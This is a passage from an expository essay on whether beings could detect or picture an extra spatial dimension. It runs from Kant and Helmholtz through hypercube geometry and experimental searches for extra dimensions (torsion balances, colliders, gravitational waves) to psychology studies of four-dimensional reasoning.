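Helmholtz's definition of picturing may be too broad to support this conclusion. If to picture something is to imagine the series of impressions one would have of it, then we can picture a four-dimensional ball passing through our space, because we would see a ball that swells and then shrinks. We cannot imagine how the ball would look to a being that saw all of it at once. But Helmholtz's visitor to a curved world keeps his ordinary eyes, and it is not obvious why a visitor to a four-dimensional world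 should need better ones.

### Kant's form of outer sense

Helmholtz used his curved spaces to argue against Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argued that we do not get the idea of space from experience, because we must already be able to place things in space to perceive them as outside us and beside one another. He concluded that space is the form of our outer sense, the order in which anything outside us must appear. Kant thought that this explained the certainty of geometry. If we had learned about space from experience, he said, we could claim only that nobody had yet found a space with more than three dimensions.

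Kant added that we cannot tell whether other thinking beings are bound by the same form. This sounds like the Flatland argument but has a different consequence. Abbott's Square fails to perceive a third dimension that is really there. For Kant, space belongs to the way things appear to us and not to things as they are in themselves. Beings whose outer sense had another form would order their experience differently, but neither they nor we would be missing a direction in which reality extends. (Kant had earlier puzzled over what distinguishes a left hand from a right, which later writers on the fourth dimension took up for their own purposes.)

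Kant also distinguished what we can think from what we can perceive or picture. He saw no contradiction in the idea of two straight lines that enclose a figure. Such a figure is impossible, he thought, only because we cannot construct it in our kind of space. In the Idomenians' geometry, any two straight lines meet twice and so enclose a figure. So on Kant's account, the form of our outer sense limits what we can picture, but a being might think consistently about a space it could never picture.

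Helmholtz replied that if we can picture spaces in which Euclid's axioms fail, then the axioms cannot be part of how we must perceive. He admitted that a strict Kantian could treat them as a definition of what it is for a body to be rigid. No measurement could then refute them, but they would not describe the world. Kant and Helmholtz do agree that we cannot picture more than three dimensions, though Kant attributes this limit to the form of our outer sense and Helmholtz to our bodies. Henri Poincaré, in *On the Foundations of Geometry* (1898), combined parts of both views. He said that sensations cannot give us the notion of space, and that the mind builds it out of elements it already has when experience gives it the occasion.

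### Inferring a dimension

Reid and James both held that the idea of depth has to come through some sense, which Reid took to be touch and James thought could be sight. Kant and Poincaré look for the source of the idea of space in the mind. A being might also infer a dimension from regularities in what it senses, much as chemists inferred that atoms exist. Reid gives no argument against this, and the Idomenians' own science contains what they would need to make such an inference.

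Suppose their reformer assigns a number, *r*, to every body and adopts two rules. When two bodies come to the same place, the one with the smaller *r* overcomes the other. When a body's *r* doubles, its visible height and breadth halve. One number now accounts for both overcoming and changes of size, which the Idomenians had explained by separate theories. The rules also predict that a body swelling in every direction will begin to overcome bodies that used to overcome it.

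So far, *r* might measure anything, such as some kind of density. A remark of Helmholtz's indicates what would make it a dimension of space. It takes two numbers to specify the pitch and loudness of a tone, but nobody can say whether a given difference in pitch is larger than a given difference in loudness. We can compare a height with a width, because we can turn a ruler from one to the other. James's stick does the same for depth. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the numbers for its two ends, and let θ be the angle between the ends as the Idomenian sees them. However the stick moves, the following quantity stays the same:

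*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂ cos θ

By the law of cosines, this is the square of the stick's length. When the stick points straight at the observer, θ is zero and the stick's length equals the difference between *r*₁ and *r*₂. As the stick turns side on, that difference shrinks and the stick's visible breadth grows. An Idomenian could discover this formula without any feeling of depth, and would then know that *r* can be exchanged for breadth by a fixed rule.

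Reid might answer that this being has a formula but still no notion of depth. That would fit badly with the rest of the *Inquiry*, where Reid argues that our sensations resemble nothing in bodies, so conceiving a quality cannot depend on having a sensation like it. He also grants that a blind mathematician could work out the visible shapes of things. The blind man, though, arrives at flat appearances by leaving out a dimension he knows by touch, whereas the Idomenian has to add one, and may never be able to imagine it. But he can add a variable to an equation as easily as we can, which would put him about where we are with the fourth dimension, able to calculate with it and perhaps unable to picture it.

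The beings on Helmholtz's infinite plane are worse off, even though they are no less able to think. They too could add a third number to their geometry, as mathematicians add a fourth to ours. But two dimensions explain every case in which one body in their world passes in front of another, so they would have no use for the number and no reason to believe that it described anything. They would have a reason only if something crossed their surface, or if the surface had a shape that they could detect by measuring.

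## How a flat being could discover a third dimension

According to step 3 of the Flatland argument, nothing in the beings' experience would reveal that something was missing. Reid's Idomenians are a counterexample, but they live among solid bodies and merely see them as flat. Beings who live in a surface have less evidence, but they can still examine whatever crosses the surface, measure the surface itself, and check how light and forces weaken with distance. To know what to look for, they must first work out what effects a third dimension would have, which they can do with arithmetic.

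### Counting corners

Abbott's Square argues for a fourth dimension by extending patterns. Lines, squares and cubes have 2, 4 and 8 corners, so he concludes that the next figure must have 16. They have 2, 4 and 6 bounding parts, so it must have 8. Both answers are correct, but a short pattern is weak evidence. The Sphere had taught him that a cube has 8 corners by having him continue the series 1, 2, 4. But 1, 2 and 4 are also the largest numbers of pieces you can cut a pancake into with zero, one and two straight cuts, and the next number in that series is 7.

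Coordinates give a proper argument. Place a square with sides of length 1 so that its corners are the points whose two coordinates are each 0 or 1. There are 2 × 2 = 4 of them. An *n*-cube, the counterpart of a square in *n* dimensions, has *n* coordinates and so 2ⁿ corners. To get an edge, let one coordinate run from 0 to 1 and hold each of the others at 0 or 1. To get a *k*-dimensional face, let *k* coordinates run and hold the other *n* − *k* fixed. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the number of *k*-dimensional faces is

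2ⁿ⁻ᵏ × C(*n*, *k*)

For the hypercube, *n* is 4, so it has 2⁴ × 1 = 16 corners, 2³ × 4 = 32 edges, 2² × 6 = 24 square faces and 2 × 4 = 8 cubes.

| Figure | Corners | Edges | Squares | Cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1 | | |
| Square | 4 | 4 | 1 | |
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Hypercube | 16 | 32 | 24 | 8 |

Sliding a cube in a fourth direction gives the same totals. The cube has 12 edges where it starts and 12 where it stops, and its 8 corners trace out 8 more on the way, which makes 32 edges.

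None of this requires a picture, or a space for the figure to exist in. A Flatlander can use the formula to work out what a cube would be like, but it gives no reason to think that cubes exist. Coordinates also let a Flatlander calculate every cross-section that a cube could show in the plane, including the triangle and hexagon that appear when it passes through corner first. We can do the same calculation for a hypercube passing corner first through our space. The cross-section starts as a tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces), which grows, loses its corners, becomes an octahedron halfway through, and then goes back through the same shapes, so we would recognize a hypercube if one ever passed through this way.

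### Timing a visitor

The Square watched the Sphere's circle shrink and concluded that he was dealing with a conjuror. He could have measured it. Suppose that a sphere of radius *R* has its center at a height *z* above the plane. Every point where the sphere meets the plane is at a distance *R* from the center. It is also at a distance *r*, the radius of the visible circle, from the point directly below the center. These distances form a right-angled triangle, so by Pythagoras' theorem

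*r* = √(*R*² − *z*²)

If *R* is 5 and *z* is 3, the circle has a radius of √(25 − 9) = 4. If the sphere descends at one unit per second from the point where it first touches the plane, *z* falls from 5 to 4 in the first second and the circle's radius grows from 0 to 3. In the next second the radius grows to 4, and it then takes three more seconds to reach 5.

A Flatlander with a ruler and a clock could record the circle's radius *r* as the sphere passes through. If the sphere has radius *R* and moves at a steady speed *v*, then *r*² = *R*² − *v*²*t*², where *t* is the time before or after the circle is largest. A graph of *r*² against *t*² is a straight line. Its height at *t* = 0 gives the sphere's radius, and its slope gives the sphere's speed in a direction the Flatlander cannot point to.

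Someone could inflate a flat balloon on this schedule, so a single visit would prove little. The evidence would be stronger if a hundred visitors of various sizes and speeds all fitted the formula, and if some took on the triangular and hexagonal shapes of a cube's cross-sections. A third dimension would then explain observations that would otherwise need a hundred separate tricks. An Idomenian could use the same kind of reasoning to infer depth from the behavior of a turning stick.

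The formula carries over to our own space. If the center of a four-dimensional ball of radius *R* is at a distance *w* from our space in the fourth direction, we see an ordinary ball of radius √(*R*² − *w*²). With *R* = 5 and *w* = 3, the radius is again 4 and the volume is about 268 cubic units. The volume reaches about 524 as the center passes through our space.

### Closed boxes and reversed gloves

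A closed curve divides a plane into an inside and an outside, and every path in the plane from one to the other crosses the curve. This is why a locked cupboard is secure in Flatland. Suppose that the cupboard is a circle of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). An object at the center can rise to height 1, move two units sideways and come down again, and it never touches the wall. A sealed steel shell in our space has the same weakness in four dimensions. An object at its center, (0, 0, 0, 0), could move to (0, 0, 0, 1), then to (2, 0, 0, 1), and then to (2, 0, 0, 0). Every point of the shell has a fourth coordinate of 0. The object's fourth coordinate is 0 only at the start and the end, when it is not at the shell. (In the same way, one could undo a knot in a closed loop of string without cutting it.)

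An empty cupboard is weak evidence of a third dimension, though, because theft or trickery could also explain it. When Fred the tile came back from his trip over the wall, the investigators had only his word for it. His story would have been harder to dismiss if the prankster had turned him over before putting him down.

Sliding or turning a letter F on a table never makes it into its own mirror image, but picking it up and flipping it does. Kant pointed out in 1768 that solid objects can have the same property in our space. A left hand and a right hand can agree in every length and angle, yet neither can fill the space that the other fills. In 1827 the German mathematician August Möbius wrote that, by analogy, a half-turn in a space of four dimensions would make a solid figure coincide with its mirror image. He added that the coincidence is impossible because such a space cannot be thought.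 But Möbius had just reasoned correctly about such a space, so he was treating his inability to picture it as an inability to conceive it.

In coordinates, the half-turn takes each point (*x*, *y*, *z*, *w*) to (−*x*, *y*, *z*, −*w*). Every point of a glove in our space has *w* = 0, so the glove comes back with only its *x* reversed, which turns a right glove into a left one. During the turn, we would see only the thin slice that acts as the hinge.

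The reversal would last after the visitor had gone, and anyone could check it. A person who made the trip would come back with their heart on the right. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids, but this person's proteins would consist of right-handed ones, so their body could make little use of ordinary food.

A twist in space could also produce this sign. A Möbius strip is a strip of paper with a half twist and its ends glued together. A being with no thickness that lived in the strip would come back reversed after going once around it, without ever leaving the surface. A space like ours could have a similar twist. If an astronaut returned reversed from a voyage across the universe, such a twist might be a better explanation than an extra dimension, but it could not explain a glove that became reversed while in a locked drawer.

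### Measuring the surface from inside

Like Helmholtz's creatures, Flatlanders could also measure the surface they live in. Mathematicians use the term intrinsic geometry for the properties of a surface that can be measured without leaving it. Suppose Flatland is the surface of a ball the size of the Earth. A surveyor walks 10,000 kilometers in a straight line, turns left 90 degrees, walks another 10,000 kilometers, turns left 90 degrees again and walks 10,000 more. On a plane, this would trace three sides of a square and leave the surveyor 10,000 kilometers from the starting point. On the ball, the surveyor arrives back at the starting point, at a right angle to the original path. The triangle's angles add up to 270 degrees, as they can in Reid's visible space.

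The surveyor can also calculate the radius of the ball. By the same rule as in Reid's geometry, an excess of 90 degrees means the triangle covers an eighth of the surface. Its area is about 63.8 million square kilometers, so the whole surface is about 510 million. A sphere of radius *R* has an area of 4π*R*², so *R* is about 6,370 kilometers.

The surveyor's measurements cannot show whether a third dimension exists. Although a radius suggests a center outside the surface, the number 6,370 summarizes how distances and angles on the surface fit together, and they would fit together in the same way if there were no center and nothing outside. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved in 1827 that a surface's curvature can be determined from measurements made entirely within it. General relativity describes the space around the Sun as curved using three dimensions of space and one of time, with no fifth dimension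 for them to curve into.

The inference also fails in the other direction. Rolling a sheet of paper into a cylinder bends it through the third dimension without stretching it, so the angles of a triangle on it still add up to 180 degrees. Flat beings on the cylinder would find that walking in one direction brings them back to where they started, but this wouldn't prove that their world bends through a third dimension. The spaceship in an old arcade game also leaves the right edge of the screen and comes back on the left, without the screen being bent.

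### Counting dimensions with a lamp

Flatlanders could get better evidence from how things spread. Suppose that a lamp sends out a fixed amount of light every second, equally in all directions. By the time the light has traveled a distance *r*, it has spread over everything at that distance. In a plane, this is a circle of circumference 2π*r*. In ordinary space it is a sphere of area 4π*r*², and in four dimensions it is a three-dimensional boundary of volume 2π²*r*³. In *d* dimensions, the size of the boundary grows as *r*ᵈ⁻¹. The same amount of light has to cover all of it, so the brightness at any one place falls off as

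1/*r*ᵈ⁻¹

Because light spreads out as it travels, doubling the distance from a source halves the brightness in a plane, divides it by four in space, and divides it by eight in four dimensions. Under Newton's law, gravity likewise weakens as 1/*r*², as expected of an influence that spreads out in three dimensions.

A Flatland physicist could test for a third dimension with a lamp and a light meter in clear air. If the reading fell to half when the distance doubled, light would be spreading in two dimensions. If it fell to a quarter, light would be spreading in three, and the physicist would have found the third dimension without pointing to it or needing a visitor from space. The method works only if whatever is measured spreads beyond the plane. If gravity did but light did not, the lamp test would fail, and the physicist would have to measure how gravity weakens with distance instead.

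An extra dimension may be smaller than the others and curl back on itself, as the direction around a garden hose does. From far away a hose looks like a line, but an ant on it can walk around it as well as along it. An influence that starts at one point of the hose at first spreads both around and along it. Once it has gone all the way around, it can only spread along the length. So if space has *n* extra small rolled-up dimensions of size *R*, gravity falls off as 1/*r*²⁺ⁿ at distances much smaller than *R*, and as 1/*r*² at much larger distances. Someone who measured gravity only over large distances would not notice the extra dimensions.

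### The proposal of 1998

Physicists were in roughly this position in the 1990s. In *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980–2000*, a memoir of particle physics, Dimopoulos (2026) recalls that his Stanford colleague Peter Michelson pointed out to him that the best laboratory tests had checked Newton's law of gravity only down to about two centimeters. Theorists routinely assumed that the law held down to the Planck length, about 10⁻³³ centimeters.

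That assumption lies behind one of the main puzzles of particle physics, which is why gravity is so weak. Dimopoulos illustrates the weakness by noting that when he lifts his arm, the electrical forces in his muscles overcome the pull of the entire Earth. In December 1996, while talking in the cafeteria of the European physics laboratory CERN, he and Gia Dvali arrived at the idea that gravity might spread into extra dimensions while everything else stays in our three. Gravity would then be weak because it is spread out, just as a lamp's light is dim once it has spread widely.

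In 1998, Arkani-Hamed, Dimopoulos and Dvali, in *The Hierarchy Problem and New Dimensions at a Millimeter*, worked out how large the dimensions would have to be. Let *M* be the energy at which gravity really becomes as strong as the other forces, and *M*ₚ the much higher energy at which it seems to do so if one ignores the extra dimensions. With *n* extra dimensions of size *R*, and in suitable units,

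*M*ₚ² ≈ *M*²⁺ⁿ *R*ⁿ

They took *M* to be about 1 TeV, an energy within reach of particle colliders. *R* is then about 10^(30/*n* − 17) centimeters.

- If *n* is 1, *R* is about 10¹³ centimeters, or two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The planets would not move as they do, so observation had already excluded this case.
- If *n* is 2, *R* is between about a tenth of a millimeter and a millimeter. Gravity would change from 1/*r*² to 1/*r*⁴ at distances that nobody had tested.
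- If *n* is 3, *R* is about a millionth of a millimeter, far too small for a laboratory test of gravity.

We would then be like Flatlanders whose bodies and light cannot leave the plane but whose gravity can. Matter and light have to stay in our three dimensions, because physicists have measured the electrical and nuclear forces at far shorter distances than gravity and would have noticed if those forces spread into extra dimensions.

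Arkani-Hamed and colleagues also checked their idea against the supernova of 1987. Gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, would have carried energy from the star's core into the extra dimensions and cooled the core too fast. The team roughly estimated that this rules out two extra dimensions unless *M* is above about 10 TeV.

### Gravity at a twentieth of a millimeter

Several groups measured gravity at shorter distances with torsion balances, which detect a weak force by how far it twists a thin fiber. Hoyle, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Sub-millimeter tests of the gravitational inverse-square law*, tested separations down to 218 micrometers, or thousandths of a millimeter. Hoyle, Kapner and colleagues, in *Sub-millimeter Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-square Law*, then reached 137 micrometers and found no departure from Newton's law. They concluded that a single large extra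 dimension could be at most 160 micrometers, and two equal ones at most 130 micrometers each.

The closest measurement came from the same laboratory at the University of Washington. In *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law* (2020), Lee, Adelberger and colleagues hung a platinum disk 54 micrometers thick from a fiber, above a second platinum disk that slowly rotated. Both disks had holes in two patterns, one repeating 18 times around the circle and the other 120 times. As the lower disk turned, its gravity tugged the upper one back and forth 18 and 120 times per turn, so the team could distinguish these two signals from background noise. The pull of the finer pattern fades faster with distance, so one run tested gravity on two scales at once.

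Most of the work went into isolating gravity from other effects. A gold-coated metal foil 10 micrometers thick, stretched between the disks, blocked electrical forces. Specks of dust could ruin a measurement at close range. The platinum was very slightly magnetic, which contributed about one percent of the signal from the finer pattern. The team measured this effect and subtracted it. They had not published results from an earlier version of the apparatus because of hints of an error they could not identify.

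Newton's law fitted the measurements very well at every separation from 3 millimeters down to 52 micrometers. Lee and colleagues concluded from this that the largest extra dimension must have a radius of less than 30 micrometers.

*Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law*, a review by Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki (2026), still gives the 2020 torsion-balance results as the latest at this scale. It also derives a tighter limit of 11 micrometers for two extra dimensions from a Chinese experiment that tested gravity only down to 210 micrometers. The 30 micrometers of Lee and colleagues is safer, because the calculation of the tighter limit assumes that the departure from Newton's law tails off gradually at distances beyond the size of the dimensions. According to the review itself, the effect of rolled-up dimensions dies away exponentially there.

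### Missing momentum

Physicists use particle colliders to look for signs of something leaving our space. If gravity spreads into extra dimensions, a hard enough collision between two protons should sometimes produce a graviton that escapes into them. The detector would then record particles flying off to one side with nothing on the other side to balance their momentum. A Flatlander could notice the same imbalance if one of two colliding disks bounced up out of the plane.

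So far, experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider at CERN have found no excess of such events. For two extra dimensions, Murata and colleagues report that the ATLAS experiment has set a lower limit on *M* of 11.2 TeV, more than ten times the value in the 1998 proposal. They calculate that the extra dimensions can therefore be at most 4 micrometers in size. For more than two extra dimensions, their review finds that colliders are the only effective test. *Search for new physics in the final state with a single photon* (2025) examines collisions that produce one energetic photon and large missing momentum, and rules out values of *M* up to 3.2 TeV for three to six extra dimensions.

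### Waves from colliding stars

Torsion balances and colliders look for small extra dimensions, while gravitational waves can test for large ones. These waves are ripples in space and time from events such as the merger of two dead stars. The energy of a wave is proportional to the square of its amplitude. If the energy falls off with distance *r* as 1/*r*ᵈ⁻¹ in *d* dimensions of space, the amplitude falls off as the square root of that, which is 1/*r* in three dimensions and 1/*r*¹·⁵ in four. So if gravitational waves leaked into a fourth dimension of space, they would be fainter than expected when they reached us, and their sources would seem farther away than they are.

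On August 17, 2017, detectors picked up gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars (GW170817), and telescopes saw the flash. *Limits on the number of spacetime dimensions from GW170817* (Pardo, Fishbach and colleagues, 2018) compared two estimates of the distance to the merger. One came from the strength of the waves, and the other from the speed at which the host galaxy is receding, which depends on how fast the universe is expanding. The galaxy is about 130 million light-years away. If the waves had begun to leak into one extra dimension after about 3 million light-years, as the analysis assumed, they would have arrived about six times too faint, and the merger would have seemed about 800 million light-years away.

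The two distances agreed. Counting time as one dimension, Pardo and colleagues found 4.02 dimensions, with an uncertainty of about 0.1, using one measured value of the expansion rate, and 3.98 using another. Their result does not apply to small rolled-up dimensions, because a dimension must be at least about as large as the wavelength, which was around 100 kilometers, to weaken a gravitational wave. The test would also lose most of its power if gravity began leaking at about the distance of the galaxy.

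Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Searching for Extra Dimensions with Gravitational Waves*, used 141 mergers. Nearly all were pairs of black holes, which give off no visible flash, so they estimated the distances statistically from a catalog of about 22 million galaxies. They found 4.38 dimensions, with a range of about 3.4 to 6.3. This agrees with four but is much less precise than the result from the single merger that telescopes saw. The estimate also depends heavily on assumptions about the distance at which gravity begins to leak.

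### Dimensions that could still be there

None of these searches has found an extra dimension, but some possibilities remain. According to *Searching for a Dark Dimension Right-handed Neutrino in KATRIN* (2025), there may be a single "dark dimension" about a micrometer across, whose size is related to the energy that drives the expansion of the universe. The 1998 calculation excluded a single extra dimension only because it set *M* at about 1 TeV. The new proposal sets *M* about a million times higher, and the same formula then gives a dimension of about a micrometer. *Neutrinos, B-L Symmetry and the Dark Dimension* (2025) notes that several groups are looking for the change in gravity that such a dimension would cause. *Supersymmetry, Large Extra Dimensions and the Gravitino Conjecture* (2026) estimates that the largest extra dimensions can be no bigger than about 10 micrometers, and that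 astrophysics allows only one or two of that size.

If an experiment found that gravity departs from Newton's law at a micrometer, physicists would still have to decide what caused it. An unknown particle that carries an extra force could have a similar effect, but an extra dimension should produce a more detailed pattern, which a single new particle would not be expected to match. A graviton moving around a rolled-up dimension would look to us like a particle with mass, since we would register the energy of its motion but not the direction. Only whole numbers of wavelengths fit around the dimension, so such particles should come in a series, with masses in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 and so on. Murata and colleagues add that for *n* equal dimensions, rolled up in the simplest way, the lightest of these particles should produce an extra force 2*n* times as strong as gravity.

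If everything in Flatland has the same height of a hundredth of a millimeter, gravity between objects closer together than that will follow a different law. So Abbott's visitor from the fourth dimension, who could not say how to measure that dimension, gave up too easily, and the Square was wrong to think that no instrument could measure a height everything shares. The experimenters in Washington tested for such a dimension without knowing which way it would point. Abbott's case holds only because he made the height infinitesimal, so that no two objects are ever close enough for it to matter.

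Step 3 is therefore false of any dimension through which things move or forces spread, if the effect is large enough for the beings to detect. How large it must be depends on their instruments. No laboratory test of gravity in 1990 would have detected a dimension half a millimeter across, but by 2004 a torsion balance would have.

Step 3 is true of a dimension that makes no difference to anything in Flatland. If Flatland is an infinite plane that nothing ever crosses, and its light and forces never leave it, its inhabitants could not find out by any experiment whether there is space above them. They could still have the idea of that space, just as we understand the question of whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived was odd or even, though we lack the evidence to answer it.

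## Whether people can learn to think in four dimensions

A physicist can test for a fourth dimension of space without being able to picture one. Helmholtz thought that our bodies prevent anyone from picturing one. But each retina receives only a flat image, and the brain builds a solid world from it using cues such as perspective and the difference between the two eyes' images. Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh (2020), in *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces*, ask whether the brain could build a four-dimensional world from flat images in the same way. A line drawing of a cube immediately looks solid, but a line drawing of a hypercube does not look four-dimensional. This may be because our brains evolved for three dimensions, or because nobody has grown up among four-dimensional objects.

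### Hinton's cubes and Boole Stott's models

Hinton thought people could not think in four dimensions because they lacked practice. In the 1880s he described how he had memorized a cubic yard of one-inch cubes, 46,656 of them, by giving each a two-word Latin name. He noticed that his knowledge depended on which way up the block was and which side was left, so he learned it again in other positions and as its own mirror image. He called this "casting out the self". A half-turn through a fourth dimension would turn the block into its mirror image, so a person who knew both as a single object would have gone some way toward thinking in four dimensions.

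In *A New Era of Thought* (1888), Hinton introduced colored cubes that represented a hypercube as a series of three-dimensional slices. A hypercube three blocks long in each of its four directions contains 3⁴ = 81 blocks. If it passed through our space, we would see three stacks of 27 cubes, one after another. Each cube's color marked which part of the hypercube it belonged to, such as a corner, an edge or the center, so that the learner could recognize the cube when the hypercube turned and different stacks appeared.

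In *The Fourth Dimension*, Hinton suggests that Plato's contrast between reality and its shadows makes sense if there is a four-dimensional being in humans, which outward experience shows in only three dimensions. If so, working with Hinton's cubes would bring out an ability people already have. But learners who say they can now picture a hypercube may be mistaken, so their reports are weak evidence that they can.

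Alicia Boole Stott (1860–1940) produced results in four-dimensional geometry that other people could check. She was a daughter of the logician George Boole, and Hinton, who married one of her sisters, showed her his cubes when she was about eighteen. She had no university education and had never learned coordinate geometry. Working alone, she found that four-dimensional space has exactly six regular solids, the counterparts of the cube and the four other regular solids of ordinary space. Three have boundaries made of 5, 16 and 600 tetrahedra, and the other three have boundaries made of 8 cubes, 24 octahedra and 120 dodecahedra, respectively. The Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli had found all six about 1850, but she did not know of his work.

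She also made cardboard models of the cross-sections that these solids would show as they passed through our space. In the 1890s she learned that the Dutch mathematician Pieter Schoute had worked out the middle cross-sections, and she sent him photographs of her models, which matched his results. The two worked together for about twenty years, and the University of Groningen gave her an honorary doctorate in 1914.

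So a person can make discoveries about four-dimensional solids without algebra. It is harder to say whether Boole Stott pictured the solids themselves. Her models are three-dimensional, and someone who knows how the bounding solids meet along their edges can work out each slice from the one before. She may have pictured a whole 600-sided figure, or she may have been extremely good at reasoning from slice to slice.

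Henri Poincaré wrote in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) that someone who devoted their life to it might perhaps manage to picture the fourth dimension. He reasoned that we never see a whole solid object at once. We see a series of flat views and learn which of our movements lead from one to the next. A geometer can calculate the views that a four-dimensional object would present, so a person could in principle learn which movements connect those too. Poincaré thought picturing a fourth dimension would amount to no more than this kind of learning, which computers later made it possible to try.

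### Finding the way back through a maze

In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (2008), Aflalo and Graziano asked five adults to practice a four-dimensional maze game on their own computers. Most played for fifteen minutes to an hour a day for several weeks. Light can travel in straight lines in four dimensions as in three, so the program could calculate how a four-dimensional corridor would look on a flat screen. The experimenters called the two directions of the fourth dimension "hot" and "cold", and colored things redder the further they lay toward hot and bluer the further toward cold.

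Each corridor had four straight stretches, each three to six blocks long, and three right-angled bends. One bend went left or right, one up or down, and one hot or cold. A wall has to stop the player at every "temperature", so it is a cube rather than a flat surface. A corridor that turned toward hot looked like a dead end to a beginner, but an experienced player noticed that a red cube was missing. At the far end, the player had to turn until they faced the starting point, which was out of sight. The program then showed how many degrees off they were.

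Someone who pointed at random would miss by 90 degrees on average. But someone with no grasp of the fourth dimension could do much better by pointing correctly in three dimensions and ignoring the remaining one. If all four stretches were equally long, they would miss by 30 degrees. With the lengths in the game, Aflalo and Graziano calculated an average miss of 28 degrees, and they accepted only a smaller error as evidence of four-dimensional ability.

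| Player | 4-D mazes played | Minutes in 4-D mazes | Average error, first ten | Average error, last ten | Average error, last ten 3-D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 323 | 97° | 16° | 17° |
| 2 | 82 | 189 | 79° | 16° | 13° |
| 3 | 52 | 98 | 64° | 8° | 12° |
| 4 | 62 | 242 | 62° | 17° | 7° |
| 5 | 164 | 215 | 73° | 28° | 15° |

Four of the five players beat the 28-degree mark, and two of those did at least as well in four dimensions as in three. The fifth did no better than three-dimensional ability can explain. The program used 100 of its 12,288 possible mazes, so players rarely saw the same one twice and could not have memorized the answers.

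Aflalo and Graziano concluded that the brain navigates by flexible rules that it can apply to new kinds of space, rather than by a built-in three-dimensional map. Ogmen and colleagues report the psychologist Ranxiao Frances Wang's objection that a player could solve the mazes by algebra. Suppose a player walks 5 blocks, turns left, walks 4, turns up, walks 3, turns toward hot and walks 6. At each turn, whatever was behind the player is now on the side they turned toward, so after the left turn the start is 5 blocks to the left. At the end, the start is 5 blocks to the left, 4 above, 3 toward hot and 6 behind. To face it, the player turns left by about 140 degrees, up by about 27 and toward hot by about 19. Each angle comes from a right-angled triangle that can be drawn on a flat page.

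Aflalo and Graziano had argued that no simple trick would work, because every turn swaps the dimensions around. But a player who uses this rule keeps track of the swaps, and because each maze had only one bend of each kind, later turns never change the earlier entries. Players didn't need to do the sums exactly, since the score after each maze would have let them find a rough version of the rule by trial and error. Most of the successful players made little progress for a while and then improved quickly, one of them abruptly at about the thirtieth maze. We would expect this if they had found a rule, though it also fits the experimenters' view that they had gained an insight into the geometry. The two explanations are similar, because anyone who applies the rule correctly understands how the four directions are related.

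Good navigation is also weak evidence because a person may get around in a space without having a mental map of its true shape. Kim (2024) found that people navigated the surface of a sphere reasonably well despite a strong bias toward flat geometry, and computer simulation suggested that they joined together small flat maps. The maze players could similarly have joined together three-dimensional pieces of a four-dimensional corridor.

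### Lengths, angles and hypervolumes

Feedback can teach people tricks, so a team that included Wang and Michael Ambinder withheld it in their 2009 experiment. As Ogmen and colleagues describe it, four adults watched a four-dimensional tetrahedron, a solid with five corners, pass slice by slice through ordinary space, then judged the distance between two corners or the size of an angle. Their answers followed the true values, which accounted for between 29 and 81 percent of the variation in their answers, depending on the person and the condition.

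*A case study on human learning of four dimensional objects* followed one experienced observer, who could make judgments about the objects without handling them. The observer succeeded whether a program showed slices or a projection, the "shadow" that a four-dimensional object casts in three dimensions.

Wang herself later raised a difficulty with this kind of test. A length has only one dimension and an angle lies in a plane, even when both belong to a four-dimensional object. Suppose that two corners appear 3 units apart in our space, and that one appears later than the other by a delay that corresponds to 4 units in the fourth direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the true distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. An observer could score well without any image of the solid, by giving a larger number when the corners were further apart or the wait between them was longer.

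In 2014, Wang therefore asked three adults to judge the hypervolume (the four-dimensional counterpart of volume) of rotating objects, without giving them feedback. The estimates again rose with the true values, and she concluded that people can represent a property that exists only in four dimensions. Andrew Frank disputed whether the task required a four-dimensional representation, and Wang replied. A correlation alone cannot settle the question, because hypervolume tends to increase with simpler properties. Doubling the sides of a hypercube multiplies its hypervolume by 16, but it also multiplies the volume of its three-dimensional projection by 8. To tell which of the two a person is judging, the experimenter has to choose objects whose apparent size and hypervolume do not rise together.

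### Hypercubes that people can turn

A 2018 experiment by Miwa, Sakai and Hashimoto came closest to Poincaré's proposal. They projected a hypercube into three-dimensional space, with each of its eight bounding cubes in a different color, and let people change their viewpoint. Ogmen and colleagues report that the twelve participants, about twenty years old on average, had up to three hours to explore before the tests. In the first test, they had to travel to a series of checkpoints in the four-dimensional space around the hypercube. Eight of the twelve got at least 70 percent right, three did poorly and one dropped out.

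In the second test, participants saw four views of a hypercube and answered questions such as which color lies opposite the green side. Seven got at least 70 percent right, three did poorly and two dropped out. People usually answer such questions about a cube by turning it in their minds. But participants could also find the answer by elimination, because nobody outside a cube or a hypercube can see two opposite sides at once. Any color that appears in the same view as green is therefore ruled out.

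The colors helped participants tell the parts apart, and Miwa's program also marked where parallel lines seem to meet in the distance. Such aids make the display easier to learn, but they also give people more ways to succeed without any sense of a fourth direction. The hues in the maze experiment had the same drawback, because a player could read their position between hot and cold as if from a thermometer. Aflalo and Graziano answered that ordinary temperature, unlike the fourth direction in their mazes, does not turn into left or right when a person rotates. This shows that players had to do more than read the color, but not that they had to picture four-dimensional space.

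*Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (He, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can perceive that a four-dimensional object is rigid. When a rigid object turns, its flat image on the retina changes shape, yet we see the object as rigid because the brain reconstructs it in three dimensions. If people could tell a rigid hypercube from one that was bending as it turned, they might be reconstructing it in four. Six students, one of them a member of the research team, wore virtual-reality headsets and saw two wire-frame objects, one above the other. Both turned, and one also deformed. The students had three seconds to pick the rigid one, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers excluded one student, who was right only 55 percent of the time and reported mostly guessing.

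The accuracy of the other five depended on which way the deforming object shifted. When it shifted left and right, they were correct 99 percent of the time with cubes and 98 percent with hypercubes. When it shifted toward and away from them, they were correct 67 percent of the time with cubes and 53 percent with hypercubes, where guessing would give 50 percent. In a second experiment, they could move their heads to look at the objects from different angles, and accuracy rose to about 97 percent for cubes and between 89 and 92 percent for hypercubes.

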